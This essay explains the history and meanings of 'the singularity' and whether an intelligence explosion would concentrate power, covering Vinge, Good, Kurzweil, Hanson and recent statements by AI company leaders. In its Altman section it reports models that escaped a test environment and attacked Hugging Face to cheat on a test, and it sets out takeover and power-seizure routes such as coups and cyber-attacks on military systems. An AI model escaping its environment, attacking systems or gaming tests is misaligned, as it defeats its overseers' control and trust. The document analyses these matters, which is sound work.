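# What "the singularity" means in debates about advanced AI, and whether it would concentrate power

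## Where the idea came from and how it leads to a claim about power

The technological singularity, usually just "the singularity", is a hypothetical future point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs no longer follow their familiar course. In most versions, artificial intelligence causes the change. The word came from mathematics and physics. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought it to a wide public, and his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is still the usual reference. Some people have since argued that if AI improved very suddenly, whoever held the best AI at that moment, whether a company, a state or a few people, could end up controlling everyone else. This claim about power depends on several conditions besides fast improvement.

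### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving as regularly as it does elsewhere. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. As x falls towards zero from above, 1/x grows without limit, and at zero it has no value.

Writers on technology mostly have in mind a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Exponential growth never does this. A quantity that doubles every two years is about a thousand times larger after twenty years and about a million times larger after forty, but it is still finite on every date. A singularity requires the doubling times to shrink quickly enough that their total is finite. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, the doubling times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen before the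 fourth year ends. This curve is x = 1/(4 − t), with t in years, and it satisfies the equation dx/dt = x², which means that the quantity's rate of growth equals its square. Any exponent above 1 in this equation produces a singularity at some finite date, while an exponent of exactly 1 produces exponential growth.

A few authors apply this to AI literally. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines an AI singularity as a "finite time blow up" of a measure of general competence, and looks for the conditions under which this could or could not happen. Its model includes a feedback loop in which a more capable system is better at obtaining and using the resources that make it more capable still.

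No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a model with a finite-time singularity must stop applying before the date it gives. The standard example is world population, which roughly followed such a curve until about the early 1970s, after which growth slowed. The scientist Heinz von Foerster turned this curve into a facetious "doomsday equation" that ended with an infinite number of people.

Physicists use "singularity" for a related kind of breakdown. General relativity predicts that gravity at the centre of a black hole becomes so intense that the theory can no longer describe space and time. In this case, the theory's failure matters more than the growth of any quantity.

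### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The idea of the singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

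The word "singularity" entered the debate through a memoir of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. The remark is one sentence long and doesn't mention thinking machines. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, although later accounts often attribute it directly to von Neumann.

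"Essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Both men knew this, but Ulam did not explain the phrase, and he may have meant only "fundamental". Von Neumann's own published remarks on the subject were more political. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he wrote that even technological changes smaller than those then expected "profoundly transform political and social relationships".

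Alan Turing argued in 1951 that once machines could think they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas. According to the same timeline, the statistician I. J. Good made a first version of his own argument in 1959. The version usually cited is from 1965. In it, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under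 control. Vinge keeps this proviso when he reprints the passage. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

The passage does not use the word "singularity". Good (1965) was not pessimistic about the ultraintelligent machine, and he opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. He declined to guess how the later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

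Good's reasoning requires the design step to repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explicitly describes this repetition, in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Good's premises do not determine how long each round takes or how much improvement it brings, and much of the later disagreement is about those two quantities.

Vinge applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the arrival of a machine like Good's. By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining, as a novelist, that writers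 could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, because no human author could see past the arrival of such minds.

The 1993 essay, which he wrote for a NASA symposium, gave the idea its familiar form. Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear:

- computers that "awake" as superhuman minds;
- large networks that do so together with their users;
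- interfaces so close that the person using them counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a runaway because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems slowly, through trials in the world, whereas humans can run trials in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and could create their own successors on an even shorter timescale.

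Vinge thought that von Neumann, in the remarks Ulam reported, was "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches. He used the word to convey that "our models must be discarded", not in its strict mathematical sense. He called the process an "exponential runaway", and an exponential has no singularity. Later writers have stretched the term further, forming at least three schools that stress acceleration, unpredictability or self-improvement.

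The 1993 essay also brought in competition. Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such a great economic, military and even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini regard this argument as new to his case, and as part of the pattern for most later arguments that transformative AI is coming. It assumes that being first is very valuable, but Vinge did not work out what the winner would gain. He worried mainly about the power of the machines, which he thought would no more be humanity's tools than humans are the tools of rabbits. He touched on power among people only in passing. One early reader had told him that enhancing individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite", and Vinge remarked that software for running group decisions would, in politics, simply "enforce the power of the persons making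 the rules".

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and takeoff

Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is now called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term standard.

In recursive self-improvement, the process that might lead there, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The term can mean a program rewriting its own code, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also includes an AI that builds an entirely new system, and cases where the gains soon taper off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that may be spread across AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing equipment. In that paper's definition, the improvements from each cycle must add to the capacity for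 making the next. If a laboratory's general ability to do research stays the same, the process does not qualify, even if AI does a growing share of the work or one component gets better.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that makes AI progress much faster than before over a short period. AI can therefore improve itself without causing an explosion, and an explosion doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Vinge was imagining a very fast takeoff when he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, while others imagine one that takes years or decades.

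### Capability and power

All these terms describe capability, meaning what AI systems can do, rather than power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power to the extent that it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. For example, an AI system may be capable of finding security holes in a bank's software, but its owner gains power only if they can exploit the holes, obtain something of value, and keep it once the bank, the police and the courts respond.

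In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that much writing on superintelligence conflates capability with power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" "slippery concepts" and propose to split intelligence into capability and power. One of their diagrams, which dkalish discusses in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, shows two views of how rising capability might lead to a loss of human control. In the view they oppose, more capable AI more or less inevitably becomes more powerful, and the remaining problem is how to control it. They think greater capability need not bring greater power, and that safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation. The distinction is useful even to people who disagree with them, because the argument about concentrated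 power is hard to state clearly without it.

### From faster research to control in four steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI research speeds itself up sharply. AI systems take over enough of the work of building AI that progress becomes several times faster than it was. This is Good's explosion, though for the argument it need only be large and quick.

2. The leader's capability lead over its rivals widens. A capability lead is how much more the leader's AI can do than a rival's on the same date; a time lead is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and that progress becomes ten times faster for any developer whose AI crosses a certain threshold. By the time the rival crosses it, the leader has had six months at the new speed, and has made what used to be five years of progress. The time lead is still six months.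 The capability lead has grown tenfold, measured in progress at the old pace.

3. Rivals cannot copy the leader's AI or catch up in time. They might try to hire its staff, steal its model files or work out its methods, and the leader would have to prevent this or outrun it. Knowing the method may not be enough, because a rival also needs computing power to use it. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

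4. The leader can turn its capability lead into control over others. Stead and Hobbs describe political, economic, military and informational routes, from a coup to a weapon that neutralises an adversary's deterrent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds some less dramatic ones: a company or country with a temporary advantage could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape national and international rules while it still has the influence to do so. Cyber-attacks would be especially attractive, they note, because the attacker can take over an enemy's military systems as well as disable them.

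This chain ends in what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the world. Stead and Hobbs describe a similar extreme, in which a single actor or small group severely disempowers most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They emphasize that last condition. Rulers have always depended on officers, officials, workers and taxpayers who could withdraw their cooperation, and AI that did those people's jobs would remove much of that check.

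The argument doesn't specify who "the leader" is. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, the leader is the AI itself, and whatever "the first strongly self-improving AI prefers" could largely determine the future of intelligent life from Earth. A company or government could be the leader only if its AI kept following instructions, which is the same condition as Good's proviso about docility.

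The conclusion needs all four steps, and each can fail while the others hold. Research might accelerate at several laboratories at once, so no gap opens between them. A gap might open and then close when someone steals or rediscovers the method. One company might stay far ahead for years and still pay its taxes, obey court orders and lose its contracts when a government objects. The debate is therefore about which steps would hold. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones have, the chance of all four is about 24 per cent.

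These chances depend on each other, however. The more sharply research accelerates, the wider the gap a given head start produces, and the less time rivals and governments have to react. Someone who expects a takeoff of weeks will therefore tend to find the later steps more plausible than someone who expects one of decades, even if they agree about everything else.

Even if one step in the argument fails, power could still become concentrated, because some routes to it don't require an intelligence explosion. Stead and Hobbs list two such routes. A country or laboratory could build up its lead gradually, or someone could seize control of existing AI systems by hacking, force or government order.

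## What writers mean by the singularity

The argument that a singularity would concentrate power starts from a sharp acceleration in AI research. Many people who predict a singularity mean something else, and some of what they predict has no bearing on who would hold power. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings from the literature and notes that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of them. In one, the singularity is the moment when technological growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean.

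### Three schools

Writers usually sort these meanings using a 2007 essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky describes three schools of thought and gives each a modest "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim".

The best-known member of the accelerating-change school is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The school's core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which means people are wrong to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when technologies, including AI, will arrive.

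Yudkowsky names the event-horizon school after the boundary around a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so a future containing better minds will differ from the present in kind, not just in its technology. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Predicting what a superhuman mind will do would require being at least as clever, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would require playing as well as Deep Blue. This is Vinge's school. In the 1983 article, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he expected the world to "pass far beyond our understanding".

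The third school is Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counts himself a member. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. If the average is below one, the process dies out. At 0.9, a single improvement leads to nine more in total, whereas at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117.

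Yudkowsky says that the three core claims support one another, though he doesn't spell out how. Presumably, technology that feeds on itself is more likely to reach the point of improving intelligence, better minds would strengthen the feedback, and a world full of such minds would be very strange to us. The strong claims, however, conflict. He imagines someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecaster contradicts the strong event-horizon claim by trying to outguess a superhuman mind, and also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, under which progress would leave the old curve as soon as machines did the research. Those two claims also conflict with each other. If the future after superhuman minds is wholly unpredictable, nobody can know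 that it will contain a rapid ascent to the limits of physics.

He also complains that many other definitions of the singularity are only definitions, without the premises and conclusion that a thesis needs. His example is the slowing-down version. Someone can define the singularity as the moment of fastest technological growth, but nothing follows from this about what the moment would be like or why it would matter. An argument from "there will be a singularity" to a claim about power also needs premises, and some senses of the word do not supply them.

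### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. He added that people put more resources into a method as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. When one method reached its limits, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, another would take its place. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It showed computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

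From such trends he estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure is correct if the rate reached at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years.

*The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which rapid technological change irreversibly transforms human life. He expects growth to look "essentially vertical" to people without enhancements, though its rate will stay finite. He also rejects the strong event-horizon claim, because he thinks people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives his date for the singularity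 as 2045.

Sandberg doubts some of the evidence for this school. Recent events outnumber old ones in lists of historic turning points, partly because people remember recent events better, and a list-maker who expects acceleration can easily pick events that show it. He also finds it odd that Kurzweil's equations assume computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, which seems likely, the equations would produce a true infinity at a definite date.

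### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The difference between Kurzweil's curves and a true infinity comes from a small change in an equation. Let C be the capability of AI, C₀ its value at the start, and k a constant. If people of fixed ability do the research, each year's improvement might be proportional to the capability already there:

dC/dt = kC, which gives C = C₀eᵏᵗ.

This is exponential growth. Now suppose that the AI does the research, so that its capability also determines how good the researchers are. Capability then enters the equation twice:

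dC/dt = kC², which gives C = C₀/(1 − kC₀t).

This is hyperbolic growth. The reciprocal 1/C falls by k every year and reaches zero at t = 1/(kC₀), when C becomes infinite.

With C₀ = 1 and k = 0.25, both curves start growing at 25 per cent a year. After four years, the exponential curve has reached 2.7. The hyperbolic curve doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, and becomes infinite at four years.

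The same series of doublings appears in an argument about chips, which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky condensed in 1996. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once human-level AIs are the engineers, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run on chips that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Yudkowsky later disowned both the argument from hardware trends and the 2021 date he drew from it.

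*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) combines the two equations. In its model, AI grows exponentially while humans design it and hyperbolically once it matches its designers. Kendiukhov illustrates this by measuring AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and setting human intelligence at a hundred times the current level of AI. AI then takes about ten years to catch up and just over two more to become infinite. He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. A weak singularity doesn't require acceleration, since even linear growth eventually passes a fixed level.

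Whether the infinity appears depends on how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth, and a small difference can decide it. In examples that Sandberg reports, if capability C grows in proportion to C multiplied by its own logarithm, growth is extremely fast but C always stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, there is a true singularity. No plausible set of measurements from the early years could tell these two cases apart, so anyone who predicts a literal infinity is relying on their choice of equation.

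Physics rules out a literal infinity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) says that the limits on how much computing a piece of matter can do are severe in principle, but that today's computers are nowhere near them. Such a distant limit hardly affects the timetable. If physics stopped the four-year series at a million times the starting speed, the speed would still double twenty times, the last time in about two minutes.

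A step that cannot be sped up makes a much bigger difference. Suppose building a new chip always takes at least three months, however fast its designers think. The first four doublings happen on schedule, but after that each one takes three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 32 times faster than at the start. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* similarly concludes that developers' capital grows at most exponentially if they can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of it and must pay interest on the loans.

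Almost nobody who uses these models expects the infinity they predict to occur. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says it is unclear whether anyone in the field does, and treats a hyperbola as a curve that may fit well until it nears some upper bound. Von Foerster's population curve shows both the use and the danger of such models. It fitted two thousand years of data and, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), put the infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but it stopped being accurate about fifty years before that date.

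Hyperbolic growth can look unremarkable for years before it becomes very fast. The introductory site AISafety.info points out that the researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" that still results in hyperbolic growth.

### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took the intelligence-explosion sense as the core meaning and turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

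1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not need a fast takeoff. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers keeps this definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

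Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would count as AI. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a simulated brain might have no understanding or consciousness. Chalmers replies that, for this argument, intelligence can be measured by behaviour alone, since machines that merely behaved like superintelligences would still transform the world.

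Good's reasoning supports the later premises, but the gains might shrink from one machine to the next. If the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine is better than the last, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Chalmers recognises diminishing returns as a possible obstacle. Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires gains that do not shrink so quickly.

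The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems. Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's conclusions but thinks he sidesteps this problem. Hutter separates a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. If an entire society of simulated people ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice no change among themselves, while people outside would see their affairs speed past. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent, but combines them in one example. If each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both quantities become infinite. He thinks only that process would fully deserve the name "singularity", although one that stopped at the limits of physics would come close enough.

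### The economists' singularity

Economists usually use "the singularity" to mean a jump in the growth rate of output. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson argues that this has already happened at least twice. While humans lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. After farming began, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution the world economy has come to double about every 15 years. Growth was fairly steady within each era and became between 60 and 250 times faster with each change of era.

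Hanson says that if another transition followed the same pattern, the world economy would double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter range fits a doubling time of 6.3 years, a figure Sandberg reports from Hanson's 1998 work. Either way, the forecast is based on two earlier transitions, and Hanson warns against confidently expecting the pattern to continue.

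Hanson suggests the cause would be machines that can replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement to a single small industry could have such an effect. Factories could produce new machine workers far faster than families can raise and educate people. The cost of these workers would fall with the cost of computing, and the more of them there were, the more people would invest in improving them. The machines need only be about as good as humans at most important mental tasks, so Hanson's singularity does not require superintelligence or an AI that redesigns itself.

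Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, finds that whether better computers would make the whole economy accelerate depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of costs rises, and growth depends more and more on the part of the economy that improves fastest. If it is below 1, computing becomes a very small part of costs as its price falls, and growth depends on whatever is still scarce. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth does not change dramatically for decades, then "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. The growth rate has no upper limit in this model, but output is finite on every date.

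In a paper whose final version was published in 2021, Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year and applied seven tests to American data. Five were negative. Productivity growth, for instance, was not accelerating. Two were positive, because capital's share of national income was rising and so was information technology's share of capital. But at the pace of the time, both shares were about a century or more from the level his model requires. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The data end in about 2014, before the present generation of AI, so the result matters less than the method, which anyone can repeat with newer figures.

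More recent economic models can produce more explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has one in which the economy reaches full automation and infinite data and output at a finite date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) dismisses infinite output as physically impossible but allows for a strong acceleration in growth. It defines the singularity as a state in which the economy and civilisation no longer need human input. This definition covers dependence on people as well as growth, and it comes closest to the worry about rulers who no longer need anyone's cooperation.

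### An attempt at one definition

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) tried to unite the various meanings of "singularity". After several years of conferences and a collection of essays by supporters and critics, he concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by mid-century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The acceleration can be in intelligence, computing, the economy or something else. By discontinuity he means a turning point in human history beyond which people cannot foresee events. He thinks the term "singularity" came more from black holes than from mathematics.

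The formula describes a typical account well, but each part of it has exceptions. The account by Hanson, whom Eden includes among the main writers on the subject, requires only human-level machines. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which machine intelligence passes the human level by improving at a constant rate rather than accelerating. People may still experience this as sudden, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the other two parts of the formula but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson sees no reason to think superintelligence more important, on the scale of cosmic history, than earlier increases in complexity.

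The formula also covers two different futures, as Eden acknowledges. The superintelligence could be a machine, or it could consist of people who have merged with their technology, as Kurzweil expects. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on the failure to say which is meant. The difference is fundamental to the question of power, because in the second future some humans are the superior minds, and everyone else's position depends on whether the enhancement is widely available.

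### What each meaning implies about power

Sandberg also distinguishes a local singularity, in which the capabilities of one entity or small group take off, from a global one, in which the whole economy changes together. This distinction matters more here than any of his nine meanings, most of which don't specify whether the singularity is local or global.

| Meaning | Main claim | What follows about who holds power |
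|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology in general speeds up along smooth curves | Nothing, because the curves have no leader and no followers |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | People cannot foresee a world with superhuman minds | In the strong version, no confident forecast is possible |
| Intelligence explosion among many developers | AI improves AI, and the gains spread | Research speeds up, but no developer need pull away |
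| Intelligence explosion inside one developer | AI improves AI, and the gains stay with that developer | The capability lead widens; control over others needs further argument |
| Superintelligence at some date (Chalmers) | AI far beyond human level will exist, absent defeaters | Nothing about who builds or controls it |
| Finite-time singularity | Some quantity becomes infinite on a definite date | It depends on whether the quantity belongs to one developer or to the world |
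| Economic singularity (Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum; Nordhaus) | Output grows many times faster | Owners of machines may gain at workers' expense, but any number of people may own them |
| Combined definition (Eden) | Superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity come together | It depends on whether the superior minds are machines or enhanced people |

From the table, only an intelligence explosion confined to one developer appears to support the first three steps of the argument about power: faster research, a wider capability lead, and rivals who cannot catch up. This is roughly right but needs two corrections.

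One concerns the word "confined". Several developers could each have an explosion and still move further apart, provided that each depends on its own AI for its research. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path, always six months behind, on each of the two growth curves from earlier. On the exponential curve, the leader's AI is always about 1.13 times as capable as the rival's. On the hyperbolic curve, it is 1.13 times as capable four years before the curve reaches infinity, 1.5 times one year before, and 7 times one month before. If the same hyperbola describes the world as a whole, as in the economist Michael Kremer's model of population and technology, everyone is on a single curve and there is no lead to widen. So the second step requires a feedback loop inside each developer, whether or not only one developer has such a loop.

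The third step also needs correcting. Describing an explosion as one whose gains stay with one developer assumes that rivals fail to copy it, but gives no reason to believe they would fail. Speed would leave rivals less time, but that is only a partial reason. Nordhaus, writing about weapons, thought that even the best-kept technological secrets slowly spread around the world. If the spread is slow, though, a leader whose advantage grows by the month may still stay ahead.

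People who expect very fast change can also disagree about whether the explosion would be local. AISafety.info describes a well-known debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, who both expected such change. Yudkowsky argued that the process of self-improvement would be sudden and local, while Hanson argued that it would be more gradual and spread across many actors.

The economic sense has implications for power that do not depend on any of these steps. In Nordhaus's accelerating case, wages rise quickly, but almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. He notes that this income could still reach ordinary people if they or their governments owned the companies. A small group would benefit only if ownership were also limited to a few people. Hutter looks at a different division, between the society of fast machine minds and the humans outside it. He thinks outsiders can mostly watch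 if the machines improve by making better use of a fixed amount of matter. But if the machines keep turning more matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would lose.

Only the strong version of the event-horizon sense undercuts confident forecasts about power, and only for the period after superhuman minds exist. People can investigate which company has the most computing power before then, and which government could seize it. Even afterwards, some results might be predictable. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to beat an amateur, and one might likewise expect a superintelligence to get its way, even if one could not say how. But we would not know whether its owners could direct it, or whether they would be a company, a government or a wider public. Someone who fully accepts the strong version cannot predict either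 that one group would rule or that competition would keep power divided.

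## How AI company leaders use the word, and objections to it

In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said the singularity had begun or was close. Most did not explain which meaning they had in mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first said humanity was past the singularity's edge, then inside it, and then just before it.

### Altman's three statements

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Event horizon" comes from Vinge's school and "takeoff" from the debate about Good's intelligence explosion, but most of the post is closer to Kurzweil's view. Altman expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" of exponential progress that always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

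An exponential curve looks like that from every point. If something doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times larger in ten years and was about a thousand times smaller ten years ago, whatever the date, so no moment on the curve stands out as the start of a singularity. Altman also forecast AI with novel insights for 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks for 2027, so he did not treat the future as unforeseeable. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code unaided. Fortune (2025) took the post's title to mean that he expected a fairly slow takeoff.

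A year later, in a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) gave its own definition of the word, the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Altman said only that he and his colleagues had reached the moment they used to talk about, not very seriously, over lunch. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that those conversations were about superintelligent AI, so he probably meant something close to the arrival of superintelligence.

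Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not prove Altman right. He thought that in a singularity, AI would escape control, set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is reasonable for loss of control, but Good's intelligence explosion could happen without meeting it, because machines could design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind while still following their owners' orders.

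Altman made his third statement in a podcast released on 6 December 2026, saying that "the SF crowd is right that we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). His three statements are in the wrong order if they all date the same event, but they make more sense if he had changed which event he meant. In December he was worried about full recursive self-improvement, which still lay ahead. He was not very confident that people could "push the button" on it without harm, and he wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast and how far it could go. But he also used the word for the present. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the conversation, he remarks that the strangest part of living through the singularity so far is how odd time feels.

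Altman's proposed limits fit badly with his first statement, that we are already past the event horizon. Nothing that crosses an event horizon can come back, so people already past one could not choose how far to fall. Unless he meant the metaphor loosely, his limits come too late.

However, his reason for wanting them is close to Vinge's idea that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports him as saying that when models become much smarter than people, it is hard to judge what they can do and how quickly. He therefore favoured a cap on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, so that people could still understand and predict events. The cap could rise as people became smarter. Altman hopes that policy can delay the unpredictability Vinge expected.

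### Hassabis, Musk and Amodei

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, he told Albergotti that in his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, 2026). This was confusing, because "foothills" suggests that the singularity is still ahead.

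He was clearer at Stanford that week, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, is the technology, and the singularity is the new human era around its arrival. He expected AGI in about 2030. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report.

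Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time. His singularity most resembles Hanson's, which also starts with machines about as capable as people. Hassabis's version does not require superintelligence, runaway self-improvement or an unforeseeable future. He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists prepare. He said he had so far seen only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive.

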